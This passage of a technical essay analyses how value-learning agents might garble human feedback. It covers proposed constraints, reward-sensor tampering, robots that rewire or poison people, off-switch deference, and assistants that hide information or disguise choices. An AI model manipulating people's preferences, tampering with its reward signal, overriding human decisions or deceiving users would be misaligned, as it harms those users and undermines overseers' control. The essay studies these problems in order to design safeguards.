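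Bertschinger and Rauh prove that there may be no such question when θ has three or more values. Suppose again that a person is equally likely to want A, B or C. The question "Is it A?" gets a "yes" with probability 5/6 from people who want A and 1/3 from everyone else. "Is it B?" works the same way for B. Each of the two experiments below ranks above both questions. Each experiment has three equally likely answers, and each answer rules out one option and makes one of the remaining two twice as likely as the other.

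| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment X | A ⅔, B ⅓ | B ⅔, C ⅓ | C ⅔, A ⅓ |
| Experiment Y | B ⅔, A ⅓ | C ⅔, B ⅓ | A ⅔, C ⅓ |

We can simulate "Is it A?" with either experiment by answering "yes" when A has probability ⅔, choosing the answer by coin toss when it has ⅓, and answering "no" when it has 0.

No question is the least informative one that ranks above both "Is it A?" and "Is it B?". Such a question would have to rank below both X and Y, or equal to them, so its posteriors would be averages of X's and also averages of Y's. If the possible posteriors are drawn as points in a plane, X's averages fill one triangle, Y's fill another, and the two overlap in a hexagon. The posteriors after "yes" and "no" to "Is it A?" are two corners of this hexagon, and those for "Is it B?" are two other corners. A corner can't be an average of other points in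 the hexagon. To rank above "Is it A?", the new question would have to produce each of that question's two corners half the time, leaving no probability for the corners of "Is it B?". The designer can still use X or Y, or ask both "Is it A?" and "Is it B?".

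## Constraints against destroying information

Ranking queries is useful only if the agent then chooses well among them. It needs no rule to make it do so if θ doesn't change, getting answers uses up nothing the agent values, and it interprets them by Bayes's rule from an accurate table. Good's theorem then implies that the agent can't gain by garbling the answers. But if no answer could change what the agent does, it also loses nothing by garbling them.

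Other agents can gain by destroying information, and several authors have proposed constraints that might stop them. Armstrong's five ways of asking are a convenient test of these constraints, since a good one should allow an honest question and forbid both robots.

### Why an agent would garble an answer

The most ordinary reason to ask a less informative question is to save time or computation. With an even prior, the emphatic question is worth 0.1 more than the casual one to a Bayesian agent that delivers A or B, so the agent will ask casually if that saves it more than 0.1. Sometimes it should, for example when this saves the person time. If it saves only its own computing time, the person gets worse service and nothing in return. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) models such choices by assigning a cost to each *information policy*, meaning each distribution of posteriors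 that averages to the prior. A constraint is the extreme case in which a policy's cost is infinite, which rules the policy out.

The problem is worse when the agent can influence its learning process. A face-value agent treats a coin toss as giving it full knowledge of its goal, so it prefers the coin for even the smallest saving.

An agent may also destroy answers that only somebody else needs. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) imagines two people who want two types of vaccine in different proportions. Each has an AI assistant that learns from what people say they want. One assistant can poison the other assistant's user, who then gives no feedback, and this changes which vaccines the other assistant makes. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the poisoning assistant has no use for the lost answers.

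Ward's remedy is to make the answers useful to the assistant. If each assistant assumes that all people have similar values, the other person's answers are evidence about its own person's values, and it may prefer hearing them to preventing them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that this works only until the assistant has learned all it can. The answers are then no longer useful to it, and it starts manipulating. Ward had listed the same weakness and was unsure whether to endorse the assumption, but thought this was the right type of solution. Shah's objection applies to any design that relies only on the agent's desire to learn to protect information, and it is a good reason to want a constraint that still binds an agent with nothing left to learn.

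### Wanting to learn, unbiased and safe

Armstrong followed *Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* with a short post, *Learning desiderata*, which splits the problem into three requirements:

1. The agent wants to learn.
2. Its learning is unbiased, so it doesn't try to push the result towards a particular goal.
3. Its learning is safe, so the process of learning doesn't harm the world.

According to the post, ordinary value learning meets only the first requirement. Another of Armstrong's ideas, *indifference*, compensates an agent for any change of goal so that it has no stake in the outcome. He thinks this meets the third requirement at most. He thinks a design called *factoring out* arguably meets all three, though problems with its counterfactuals may make it unsafe. As a possible ideal, he imagines an oracle that is safe because it is confined to a box. It is unbiased because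 it tries to learn what people would have valued in a world where it didn't exist.

With an even prior, all five ways of asking are unbiased, so only the other two requirements can exclude any of them. Safety excludes both robots, because rewiring people harms them. But an agent could leave people alone and toss the coin in private, like the domestic robot that sets its own switch. This harms nobody, and the agent can claim to want to learn, since it wants to find out how the coin lands. To exclude the private coin, the first requirement would have to specify what the agent should want to learn about.

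### Guarded learning

Armstrong himself tried to meet the first two requirements with a design called guarded learning. Suppose the agent puts weight $w$ on one goal and $1-w$ on another. For each $w$, let $f(w)$ be the score the agent expects from the best policy for that mixture of goals, as measured by the same mixture. Like the value curves in earlier examples, $f$ is convex.

For example, suppose delivering A is worth 3 if A is the right goal, delivering B is worth 1 if B is, and the agent can deliver only one. Then $f(w) = \max(3w,\, 1-w)$. At an even split, the agent delivers A and expects 1.5. If it is about to find out which goal is right, it expects the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. Armstrong wants to encourage this move from the curve up to the line that joins its ends, and to discourage moves along the curve, in which the agent makes A its goal and scores 3.

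He could have required every action to leave the expected weights where they were, but thought this too strict. An action that leads to the first goal 51% of the time and the second 49% of the time is slightly biased and still very informative. He therefore adds a correction to the agent's score for each action:

$$E(U_t \mid \pi_{t+1}) - E(\bar U_{t+1} \mid \pi_{t+1}).$$

Here $U_t$ is the agent's present mixture of goals, $\bar U_{t+1}$ is the average of the mixtures it might have after the action, and $\pi_{t+1}$ is the policy it will then follow. If the action is unbiased, the two mixtures are equal and the correction is zero. If the agent forces its goal to A, it scores 3, but the correction is 1.5 − 3 = −1.5, and the total of 1.5 is no better than leaving its goal alone. In general, the corrected score for forcing a goal is what that goal's best policy scores under the present mixture,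 which is at most what the present mixture's own best policy scores.

The correction doesn't remove all steering. Take an action that makes the agent certain of A with probability $x$ and certain of B otherwise. Its score is $1 + 2x$, the correction is $-0.5 + 3x - 4x^2$, and the total is

$$0.5 + 5x - 4x^2.$$

This equals 2 at $x = ½$, but it peaks at about 2.06 when $x = 5/8$. The agent would therefore make the more rewarding goal more likely, but not certain.

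The correction also doesn't discourage the coin toss. A fair toss is unbiased, so the correction is zero and the agent still rises from 1.5 to 2. Armstrong recognized this when he considered whether the design would survive if the agent built other agents. He concluded that an agent divided evenly between two goals would certainly build a subagent to choose one at random and force it on the original. Guarded learning ranks the five ways of asking the same way plain unbiasedness does, with the four that produce an answer tied for first.

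### Consistency-preserving actions

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, turned conservation of expected ethics into a restriction on actions. In their model, a person with an unknown utility function $u$ looks at the state of the world $s$ and sends the agent a reward $u(s)$. The agent may have tampered with its sensor, in which case it sees something else. It has two sets of probabilities:

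- $B(r \mid s)$ is its forecast of the reward it will *see* in state $s$, taking account of any tampering.
- $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the person's *true* reward in state $s$ would be $r$. The agent finds it by adding up $C(u)$, the prior probability of each utility function, over those that give $s$ a value of $r$.

An action $a$ is *consistency-preserving* if the two agree in every state that might follow it:

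$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for all } r.$$

If a chess-playing agent reprograms its sensor to report victory, it forecasts a reward of 1 with certainty. Its beliefs about $u$ don't make victory certain in that state, so the action fails the constraint, and the agent doesn't need to be told which actions count as tampering.

Everitt and Hutter prove that this removes the motive to tamper. The agent's average posterior for $u$ is the sum, over all possible rewards, of the posterior after each reward times the forecast probability of that reward, $B(r \mid s)$. By Bayes's rule, each posterior is the prior $C(u)$ times the probability of the reward if $u$ is the true utility function, divided by $C(r \mid s)$. After a consistency-preserving action, $B(r \mid s)$ and $C(r \mid s)$ are equal and cancel. This leaves $C(u)$ times a set of probabilities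 that add up to 1, so the average posterior equals the prior. The action's value then reduces to $\sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which depends on the state of the world but not on the reward the sensor reports.

Everitt and Hutter's examples also show which sensor changes the constraint allows. Suppose the agent can either lose a game (state 2) or stay in a neutral position (state 1). Losing is worth −1 under the true utility function, which has probability 2/3, and +1 under the alternative. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at +1, which appears to prove the alternative. The constraint prevents this. Everitt and Hutter say the agent may still fix the sensor at 0 or flip the sign of every reward, but their definition allows these changes only in the neutral position, where neither affects the reported reward.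 After a loss, a flipped sensor would report +1 with probability 2/3, though the true reward is +1 with probability only 1/3. The constraint would allow the flip after a loss if the two utility functions were equally likely.

The paper also includes a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions and four kinds of sensor: honest, inverted, stuck at the lowest reward and stuck at the highest. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose the sensor stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, only states with an honest sensor met the constrained agent's condition. States with an inverted sensor usually failed it too, because the prior was lopsided. The simulation did not include a sensor that reported at random.

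Everitt and Hutter suggest that the signal could also be advice from a person, so we can apply their condition to the five ways of asking. Let $C$ follow the table for the emphatic question, which people answer correctly 90% of the time, and suppose the agent is 70% sure that the person prefers A. A genuine answer is then "A" with probability 0.66.

| Source of the answer | Forecast chance of "A" | Genuine chance of "A" | Verdict |
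|---|---|---|---|
| Emphatic question | 0.66 | 0.66 | allowed |
| Reversing robot | 0.34 | 0.66 | forbidden |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.66 | forbidden |
| Coin weighted 66:34 | 0.66 | 0.66 | allowed |

This improves on the face-value version of unbiasedness, which rejected the emphatic question at this prior. But the weighted coin still passes, and at an even prior the fair coin and the reversal also pass. The agent interprets the weighted coin's "A" as if a person had said it, so it expects a payoff of 0.9. The true payoff is 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34, or about 0.56, which is less than the 0.7 it would get by not asking.

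The condition rules out some random rewiring because it applies to every possible state separately. A robot that rewires someone to say "A" has created a state in which "A" is certain, so random rewiring fails the condition if the agent's description of the state includes the rewiring and its result. The robot passes if the description leaves out the result, or if it makes people toss a coin each time they answer. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could be relaxed to hold only on average over states, but random rewiring would then satisfy it again.

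The condition is weak because it compares only averages. $C(r \mid s)$ is the average of a table's rows, weighted by the prior, but the information in an answer lies in the differences between the rows. A suitably weighted coin therefore satisfies the condition even though its rows are identical and its answers carry no information.

Everitt and Hutter address lost information by citing the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that modifying a signal can't make it more informative. They expect their agent to prefer a better-informed posterior. But the agent computes its posterior from $C$, which treats whatever the agent sees as genuine, so it would rate the weighted coin just as informative as the emphatic question. Their proofs also cover only a single action followed by a single reward, after which the agent has no chance to use what it has learned. They leave longer interactions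 to future work.

### Limits on how far people may change

A constraint can apply to people's preferences instead of the agent's beliefs. Kanwal and Tran propose comparing how preferences develop under the agent's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, such as minimal intervention. At each time $t$ they measure the distance

$$d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\; E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

between the expected preferences, and they limit both its size at any one step and its total over time.

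Both robots pass at an even prior. If a preference for A counts as 1 and a preference for B as 0, the expected preference is ½ whether the agent leaves people alone, a robot rewires them at random, or a robot gives everyone the opposite preference. The distance is therefore zero for both robots, so even the strictest limit allows them. Measuring each person's change before averaging would detect both robots' effects, with an average change of ½ for random rewiring and 1 for reversal. Kanwal and Tran list four other requirements, one of which might stop the robots. For example, they limit conflict between a person's passing wants and deeper commitments, and a crude rewiring could well create such conflict.

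The post *Optimisation in manipulating humans* suggests a different test, under which learning is honest if people's final values don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. The test should catch its target, an AI that works hard to turn people into supporters of a goal it already favours. But random rewiring and reversal both pass, because the AI's values don't affect either outcome. A coin decides the outcome of random rewiring, and people's original preferences decide the outcome of reversal.

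### What uninfluenceable learning still allows

Uninfluenceable learning does much better. Let θ be the preference before any robot interferes, and let the agent have an accurate table for each way of asking. This is the Bayesian learner that Christiano defended, and neither robot can fool it. It expects no more from either robot than from an emphatic question, so it has no reason to build either robot if building takes any effort.

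*Reward function learning* lists three uninfluenceable processes that are still bad. One never learns anything. Another finds out what an adult wants and does the opposite. A third asks an infant, who answers at random, and treats the reply as the truth.

No constraint on information can fix an agent that does the opposite of what people want. Such an agent has every reason to ask clearly and listen closely, because accurate answers help it deliver the wrong thing 90% of the time. The infant is a case of choosing the wrong θ. A constraint could help with the process that never learns. Its agent has no use for anyone's answers, so it will scramble them if doing so is even slightly convenient, and whoever needs those answers later loses them.

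The post also suggests that designers who rely on human feedback might tolerate a little rigging for other advantages, so a constraint on queries is more useful if it doesn't assume the process is uninfluenceable.

### Three rules in Blackwell's terms

The closest published rule concerns information flowing the other way, from an assistant to a person. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an assistant's action as interfering with what a human observes if another action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human strictly more information, in Blackwell's sense. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for the questions an AI asks, so the three rules below are unpublished adaptations of this idea. All three compare tables for complete histories. The designer fixes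 θ beforehand, and the tables' entries don't come from the agent.

Under the **no needless garbling** rule, *the agent may not choose a query policy that is a strict garbling of another available policy with the same other effects.* A garbling is strict if the other policy isn't also a garbling of it. For example, if the agent asks the emphatic question, it may not corrupt one reply in eight as it records them, because it could have asked the same person the same question and kept the replies intact. The rule also forbids deleting a record that looks worthless alone but is needed to interpret another.

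The rule is less useful for the robots because rewiring someone is itself an effect, one that a plain question doesn't have, so the rule can't compare the two. If we ignore the rewiring and assume equal costs, the rule forbids the random robot, the casual question and silence, and allows the emphatic question and the reversal. An agent could also avoid the rule by making its garbled policy a second faster, because the effects would no longer be the same.

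The **floor** constraint requires whatever the agent asks to be at least as informative as a plain question that the designer has chosen. If $Q_0$ is the table for the plain question and $P_\pi$ the table for the agent's policy, there must be a noise matrix $K$ with $P_\pi K = Q_0$. This applies even if the two differ in other effects, so the agent can't avoid the constraint by saving a little time. The constraint also doesn't depend on the prior. The 66:34 coin passed the consistency condition because it suited an agent that was 70% sure of A, but it fails the floor because its table has identical rows, and no noise can turn identical rows into the table for an honest question.

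**A floor with a tolerance** requires that the deficiency of the agent's policy relative to the plain question not exceed a set amount ε. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, ε also limits the expected loss. Some tolerance is unavoidable because the tables contain sampling error.

| Option | Floor set at the casual question | Floor set at the emphatic question | Deficiency of at most 0.15 relative to the emphatic question |
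|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | fails | fails | fails |
| Ask casually | passes | fails | passes |
| Ask emphatically | passes | passes | passes |
| Rewire at random | fails | fails | fails |
| Rewire to the opposite | passes | passes | passes |

Kim and Obara's weighted garbling would give another kind of tolerance, a guaranteed share of the plain question's value, which a linear programme can also compute. This tolerance is much stricter than deficiency on the casual question. If an agent must be 85% sure before it acts, the emphatic question is useful, but the casual one is worthless because it never raises the agent's confidence above 80% from an even prior. No positive share is guaranteed, so the casual question would fail whatever positive share the designer required. Deficiency seems the better choice if stakes are modest and known, and the guaranteed share seems better if a few decisions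 matter far more than the rest.

The tolerance also covers information lost through suspicion alone. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the random robot reached a person before that person was asked the question. To that observer, the emphatic answer is right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, even if the robot never reached the person. Ward makes a similar point that manipulation can make answers harder to interpret even when it doesn't happen, if the observer can't tell whether it did.

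### Reversal passes every rule about information

The reversing robot passes all three rules because it ranks equal to the emphatic question, and adjusting the floor or tolerance won't change that. Rauh and colleagues note that a reversible relabelling of the answers never affects the ranking. Every constraint that can be written as a cost on distributions of posteriors, as in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, has the same problem, because the two options produce the same posteriors and therefore have the same cost.

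Ward proves a theorem with the same distinction. If a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and the behaviour it picks doesn't depend on what the person wants, then nobody can learn the person's preferences from the behaviour, as with the random robot. Ward adds that if the behaviour does depend on the person's preferences, an observer who knows how the manipulator maps preferences to behaviour may still be able to learn them, as with the reversing robot when the observer knows about it.

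Reversing people's answers preserves the information in them, but to use it the learner has to interpret the answers by Bayes's rule, using the table for what actually happened. With a floor alone, an agent that takes answers at face value can still reverse them and act on the reversed answers, for a true payoff of 0.1. Also requiring the learner to interpret answers this way raises the payoff to 0.9, the same as for the honest question.

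The robot still rewires people, though. If it changes what they want as well as what they say, someone who wanted A may now sincerely want B. The robot hears "B", infers that the original preference was probably A, and delivers A. It scores well on the θ that the designer chose, but the person gets something they no longer want, and the robot has altered their mind without permission.

The first rule could be extended to exclude this by forbidding the agent to choose a policy if another is at least as informative, has other effects that are at least as good, and is better in at least one of these respects. Leaving people as they are is surely better than rewiring them, so the agent couldn't choose the reversal when it could ask the honest question instead. But the extended rule requires a ranking of effects on people, as Armstrong's third requirement did, and that ranking can't be derived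 from Blackwell's tables.

### Preserving information without maximising it

Without the clause about other effects, the agent would have to choose the most informative query available, regardless of what else it did to people. Suppose the agent could also interrogate people for a whole day and get the right answer 99% of the time. The emphatic question is a garbling of the interrogation, since randomly flipping about one in eleven of the interrogation's answers reproduces the emphatic question's accuracy. The agent would therefore have to interrogate everyone, or scan their brains if that were more accurate still. Ward raises the same danger for the assumption of shared values, which could lead an agent to use a person as an "information pump".

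Most of the information the agent extracted would be useless anyway. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues criticise methods that choose questions to determine every parameter of a person's reward function. Many parameter values give the same reward, and many rewards lead to the same behaviour, so a robot can waste questions on distinctions that will never affect what it does.

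A floor has no such tendency, because it only sets a minimum, above which the agent weighs benefits against burdens as usual. Suppose the burden on the person is 0.02 for a casual question, 0.05 for an emphatic one and 0.3 for the interrogation. The net payoffs for a Bayesian agent are 0.78, 0.85 and 0.69, so it asks the emphatic question rather than interrogating the person. The designer has to set these burdens, since an agent that is still learning what people value may not know how much they dislike interrogation.

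Even a floor is too strict if silence counts as a failure, as it does in the table. An agent would still have to ask when it is nearly certain of the answer or its user is asleep. The designer could exempt silence, but then the agent could avoid asking when it expects the answer to lower its score. In the gridworld experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the agent whose parents would both say "doctor" kept away from them for this reason. Interpreting answers by Bayes's rule removes that motive when θ is fixed, because free information then can't lower the agent's expected score.

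A better way to exempt silence is to apply the floor to later questions: *after anything the agent does, a plain question must reveal at least as much about θ as it would have before.* Silence passes because the rule doesn't require the agent to ask anything, and the two honest questions pass too. The random robot fails because anyone who asks the person later will hear only how the coin landed, and poisoning a rival's user fails because that person no longer answers. The rule also applies to an agent that is already certain about θ, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the agent knows. This answers Shah's objection. The rule would still need a tolerance, because an honest question can influence the answer to the next one, and it would still allow the reversing robot if later questioners knew what the robot had done.

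## When more information makes things worse

Under the constraints on garbling, a more informative query is at least as good as a less informative one. Good's theorem supports this for a single agent that interprets answers by Bayes's rule, has an accurate table and stays free to choose its action afterwards. A more informative query can lead to a worse result if any of these conditions fails, or if a second person is involved whose behaviour depends on what they see.

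### Learners that misread the answers

Suppose an agent asks a question twice and the person repeats their first answer, but the agent wrongly treats the two answers as independent. People answer the emphatic question correctly 90% of the time, so after hearing "A" twice in reply to it, the agent should put the odds on A at 9 to 1. Instead it squares them, to 81 to 1. Suppose also that acting on A gains 1 if the person prefers A and loses 19 if they prefer B, so acting is worthwhile only above 95% confidence in A.

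| Question | Correct probability after "A" | The agent's probability | What it does after "A" | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | – | – | – | 0 |
| Casual, asked twice | 0.80 | 0.94 | Nothing | 0 |
| Emphatic, asked twice | 0.90 | 0.99 | Acts on A | −0.5 |

The answers to the casual question are a garbling of the answers to the emphatic one, meaning they are the same answers with noise added. Yet this agent does better with the casual question, because the weaker answers don't make the agent confident enough to act.

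Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows how general the problem is. He considers agents whose final belief is a fixed function of the correct Bayesian posterior, whatever experiment produced it. The agent uses this distorted belief to choose an action, but the action's value is calculated with the correct probabilities. Only agents who follow Bayes's rule never lose by switching to a more informative experiment and also, for every strict improvement, gain in at least one decision. With an even prior, squaring the odds is a fixed distortion of this kind, so the theorem covers the agent in the table.

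There is an exception if θ has two values and an agent only has to avoid losses. An agent that uses Bayes's rule but caps its confidence, say at 80% in either direction, is never hurt by better information, though it can't use information that should raise its confidence above the cap. With three or more values, the only continuous rules that guarantee an agent never loses from better information are Bayes's rule and holding one belief regardless of the evidence. Whitmeyer constructs a further exception that is not a fixed distortion, a cap that loosens as the experiment becomes more informative.

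Overreacting to information is more dangerous than underreacting. If the stakes are high enough, an agent that overreacts can lose any amount compared with having no information. Whitmeyer cites earlier results by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri that an agent that underreacts, moving only part of the way from its prior to the correct posterior, never does worse than with no information. But it can still do worse with more information than with less. In Whitmeyer's example, acting either gains 20 or loses 30, so it is worthwhile only above 60% confidence. One experiment moves an even prior to a probability of either 0 or 3/4. A more informative experiment replaces the 3/4 with either 5/8 or 7/8, which are equally likely. A Bayesian acts at 5/8, 3/4 and 7/8, and averages 5 from either experiment. An agent that moves only halfway treats 3/4 as 5/8 and acts, but it treats 5/8 as 9/16 and does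 nothing. It therefore averages 5 from the first experiment and only 4.58 from the second.

The agent that asked twice applied Bayes's rule correctly, but its table was wrong because it described two independent answers when there was only one. Following Bayes's rule therefore doesn't protect an agent whose model of human answers is wrong. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that other ways of updating can outperform Bayes's rule when the model is wrong. In this case, an agent with the same faulty table would reach the correct odds of 9 to 1 if it gave each answer half its usual weight.

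According to *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), more informative data can hurt under a given rule exactly when the rule's expected loss is not a concave function of the correct posterior. The expected loss of the agent in the table is not concave. The agent acts whenever the correct probability of A is above about 0.81, although it should wait for 0.95, so its expected loss jumps at 0.81. Averaging over several rules can smooth out such jumps. So a designer who doesn't know which rule someone will apply to the answers may be able to rely on better data helping on average, even if it could hurt under each rule separately.

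If a value learner's model of people may be wrong, it seems safer for it to give their answers too little weight than too much. Setting a minimum quality for its questions isn't enough. If the minimum were the quality of the casual question, the emphatic question would meet it and still leave this agent worse off.

### Learning from people and deferring to them

An agent that interprets answers correctly may still refuse to let a person decide. The usual model of this is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. A robot can carry out an action, do nothing, or propose the action and let a human approve or reject it. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is uncertain what that is. If the human always approves what is good for them and rejects what is bad, the robot never does better by bypassing them.

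*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why this result may not hold for real AI systems. First, an agent may not value learning. Some decision theories give extra weight to bad outcomes, and others allow probabilities to be imprecise. Agents that follow these theories sometimes prefer to avoid free information because it might mislead them. Even an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can rationally refuse information if it isn't certain that it will update by Bayes's rule. Neth expects capable agents to have such doubts, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

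The second reason is that an agent may value learning but doubt that it will learn what the person really wants. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. He thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's reply is always correct, she approves 90% of the time, with an average utility of 45, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose that with probability ε her reply is misleading, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Deferring is then worth

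$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

In Blackwell's terms, the misleading reply is a garbling of a perfect one, but Good's theorem still applies to it. If ε is 2%, hearing Alice's reply and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Rob would book even if she said no. Deferring is worth only 39.7 because he must then obey her. An agent that prefers more information therefore has a reason to listen but not always to comply, and no constraint on its query policies changes that.

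Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule a reply that is probably a mistake, provided Rob's prior is reasonable. If the prior is strange, the same reasoning can justify ignoring people who mean what they say. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly in advance. If the robot's deference depends on its prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which Neth thinks is probably just as hard. Making the robot assume that people never send misleading signals is also unattractive, because it would then have a poor model of human psychology. Neth's objection looks sound against the claim that the robot is guaranteed to defer. He also argues that failures to defer are unlikely to be very rare, but he doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

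### When an assistant hides things from a person

In the cases so far, information flowed from the person to the AI. Emmons and colleagues study the other direction, in games where a human and an assistant share a goal but each may see only part of the situation. Interference means that the assistant needlessly gives the human a garbled view.

In the simplest case, an assistant gains nothing by interfering with what the human sees. The assistant installs software on a remote machine, with a 50% chance of success, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the human doesn't run it. If the assistant turns on logging, the human runs the experiment only when the installation worked, which raises the expected value to 0.5. The best assistant therefore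 reveals its errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Lang and colleagues, in which training on human approval gave an assistant an incentive to hide error messages.

Things are different if the assistant knows something it can't say. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible, but all it can do is remove entries from the list. If four versions are available and only one is compatible, she has a one in four chance of picking it from the full list, but she is sure to pick it if the assistant hides the other three.

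Emmons and colleagues judge this behaviour at two levels:

- At the *action level*, each removal is interference. Considered on its own, a list with a missing entry reveals less than the full list. Of the assistant's 1,024 possible actions, only removing nothing is free of interference.
- At the *policy level*, the human knows the assistant's rule. If the rule is to remove exactly the incompatible versions, the shortened list tells her which versions are both available and compatible, and the full list can't tell her that.

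Neither list is a garbling of the other at the policy level, because the full list also shows which incompatible versions are available. A designer who inspected each action separately would therefore forbid the assistant's most helpful behaviour, for the same reason that testing questions one at a time misjudges a series of them.

The policy-level definition can be demanding, however. If the assistant knows that a door is locked and could show the human this by visibly trying the handle, then not trying it counts as interference.

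Emmons and colleagues prove that the best pair of human and assistant policies never requires interference at the policy level. Interference at the action level is also unnecessary if the assistant has no private information or can tell the human everything it knows. The main step is the simulation argument from Blackwell's theorem, in which the assistant hands over the original observation and the human adds the noise herself. The argument doesn't work for single actions when the assistant has private information, because the choice of what to hide can itself convey that information.

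These results assume that the human knows the assistant's policy and responds to it in the best possible way. They also assume that messages take no effort to send and are easy to understand. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this always holds in practice, and they expect interference to remain relevant even where an assistant can send text.

### Disguising a choice to learn a preference

Another of their examples concerns a value learner more directly. A human is choosing between two machines, or nodes, in a computing cluster. Some nodes specialise in graphics processors (GPUs) and others in ordinary processors (CPUs), which are made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. It sees which node she picks and must later choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. Getting that later choice right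 is worth 10, while getting her favourite brand of CPU now is worth 1.

Suppose both nodes are in fact CPU nodes, one from each maker. If the assistant describes them truthfully, she picks her favourite brand and reveals nothing about GPUs. If it describes one of them as a GPU node, her choice reveals her main preference. With all preferences equally likely and independent, the expected payoffs are:

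| What happens | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful description, she picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| One node disguised as a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Truthful description, and she states her main preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Protecting what she sees can thus conflict with learning what she wants. Let θ be her preference between GPU and CPU nodes. If we treat both messages as queries, the truthful description reveals no more about θ than a coin toss, while the disguise reveals θ perfectly. A minimum requirement for information about θ would reject the truthful description and accept the disguise.

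The human could make the disguise unnecessary, without an extra channel, by picking the first node to signal that she likes GPUs and the second to signal that she prefers CPUs, ignoring the brands. This would work as well as the disguise, but she and the assistant would need to have agreed on a code that overrides her immediate preference, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible. They prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies needs either interference or a human who deliberately picks something other than her favourite. Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't help, because the human is the one with something to communicate. If both can send messages, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant hides nothing and the human picks what she likes.

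An assistant could just ask. Emmons and colleagues accept this for a single decision but note that an assistant with many decisions to make would become a nuisance. That is a weak excuse for deceiving someone, particularly since one honest question about GPUs would inform many later decisions. The example is more useful as a warning that an agent penalized for every question, but not for using a disguise, has an incentive to use the disguise.

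### People who err more when options are close

The third motive for interference is human error. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which says which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary that says only which is better. The summary is a garbling of the manual. A person who made no mistakes would average 4 with either document.

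Suppose instead that her choices contain the Boltzmann noise described earlier, which makes errors more common when the options seem closer in value. With reliability $\beta = 1$, the two documents lead to

$$\text{manual: } \tfrac12\left(\frac{7}{1+e^{-7}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}\right) \approx 3.86, \qquad \text{summary: } \frac{4}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 3.93.$$

With the manual, she almost never makes a mistake when the difference is 7, but she makes one 27% of the time when it is 1. With the summary, she always sees an expected difference of 4 and makes a mistake less than 2% of the time. The few mistakes that the summary causes in the important cases do less harm than the many it prevents in the minor ones.

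The result depends on how reliable she is, and it can go either way:

| Reliability $\beta$ | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3.71 | 3.86 | 3.94 | 3.997 |
| Summary | 3.52 | 3.93 | 4.00 | 4.000 |

A very unreliable person does better with the manual, because a difference of 7 is large enough for even her to notice. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general when $\beta$ is small enough. A highly reliable person does slightly better without details that can't change which option is best.

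Emmons and colleagues introduce the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The person in the example errs because she sometimes learns from the manual that little is at stake. If she read the manual and remembered only which setting was better, she would do as well as she would with the summary. The case for hiding the details therefore depends on the Boltzmann model being right about this kind of error, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

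### The product-choice experiment

To see how these motives combine, Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing one of five products. A product's value is the sum of two attributes, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees the first attribute of every product, and the assistant sees the second attribute of some of them. The assistant can't speak, but it hides a fixed number of products, those with the lowest expected second attribute. The human then chooses among the rest by the Boltzmann rule, using only the first attribute.

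They ran 30,000 trials per setting. In one set of runs, the assistant saw two second attributes while $\beta$ varied from 0.01 to 100. In another, the number it saw varied from zero to five. The extreme cases can be worked out exactly, for a human who picks at random and for one who always takes the best visible product:

| Human | Attributes the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
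|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.13 | **1.21** |
| Never errs | 0 | **1.33** | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
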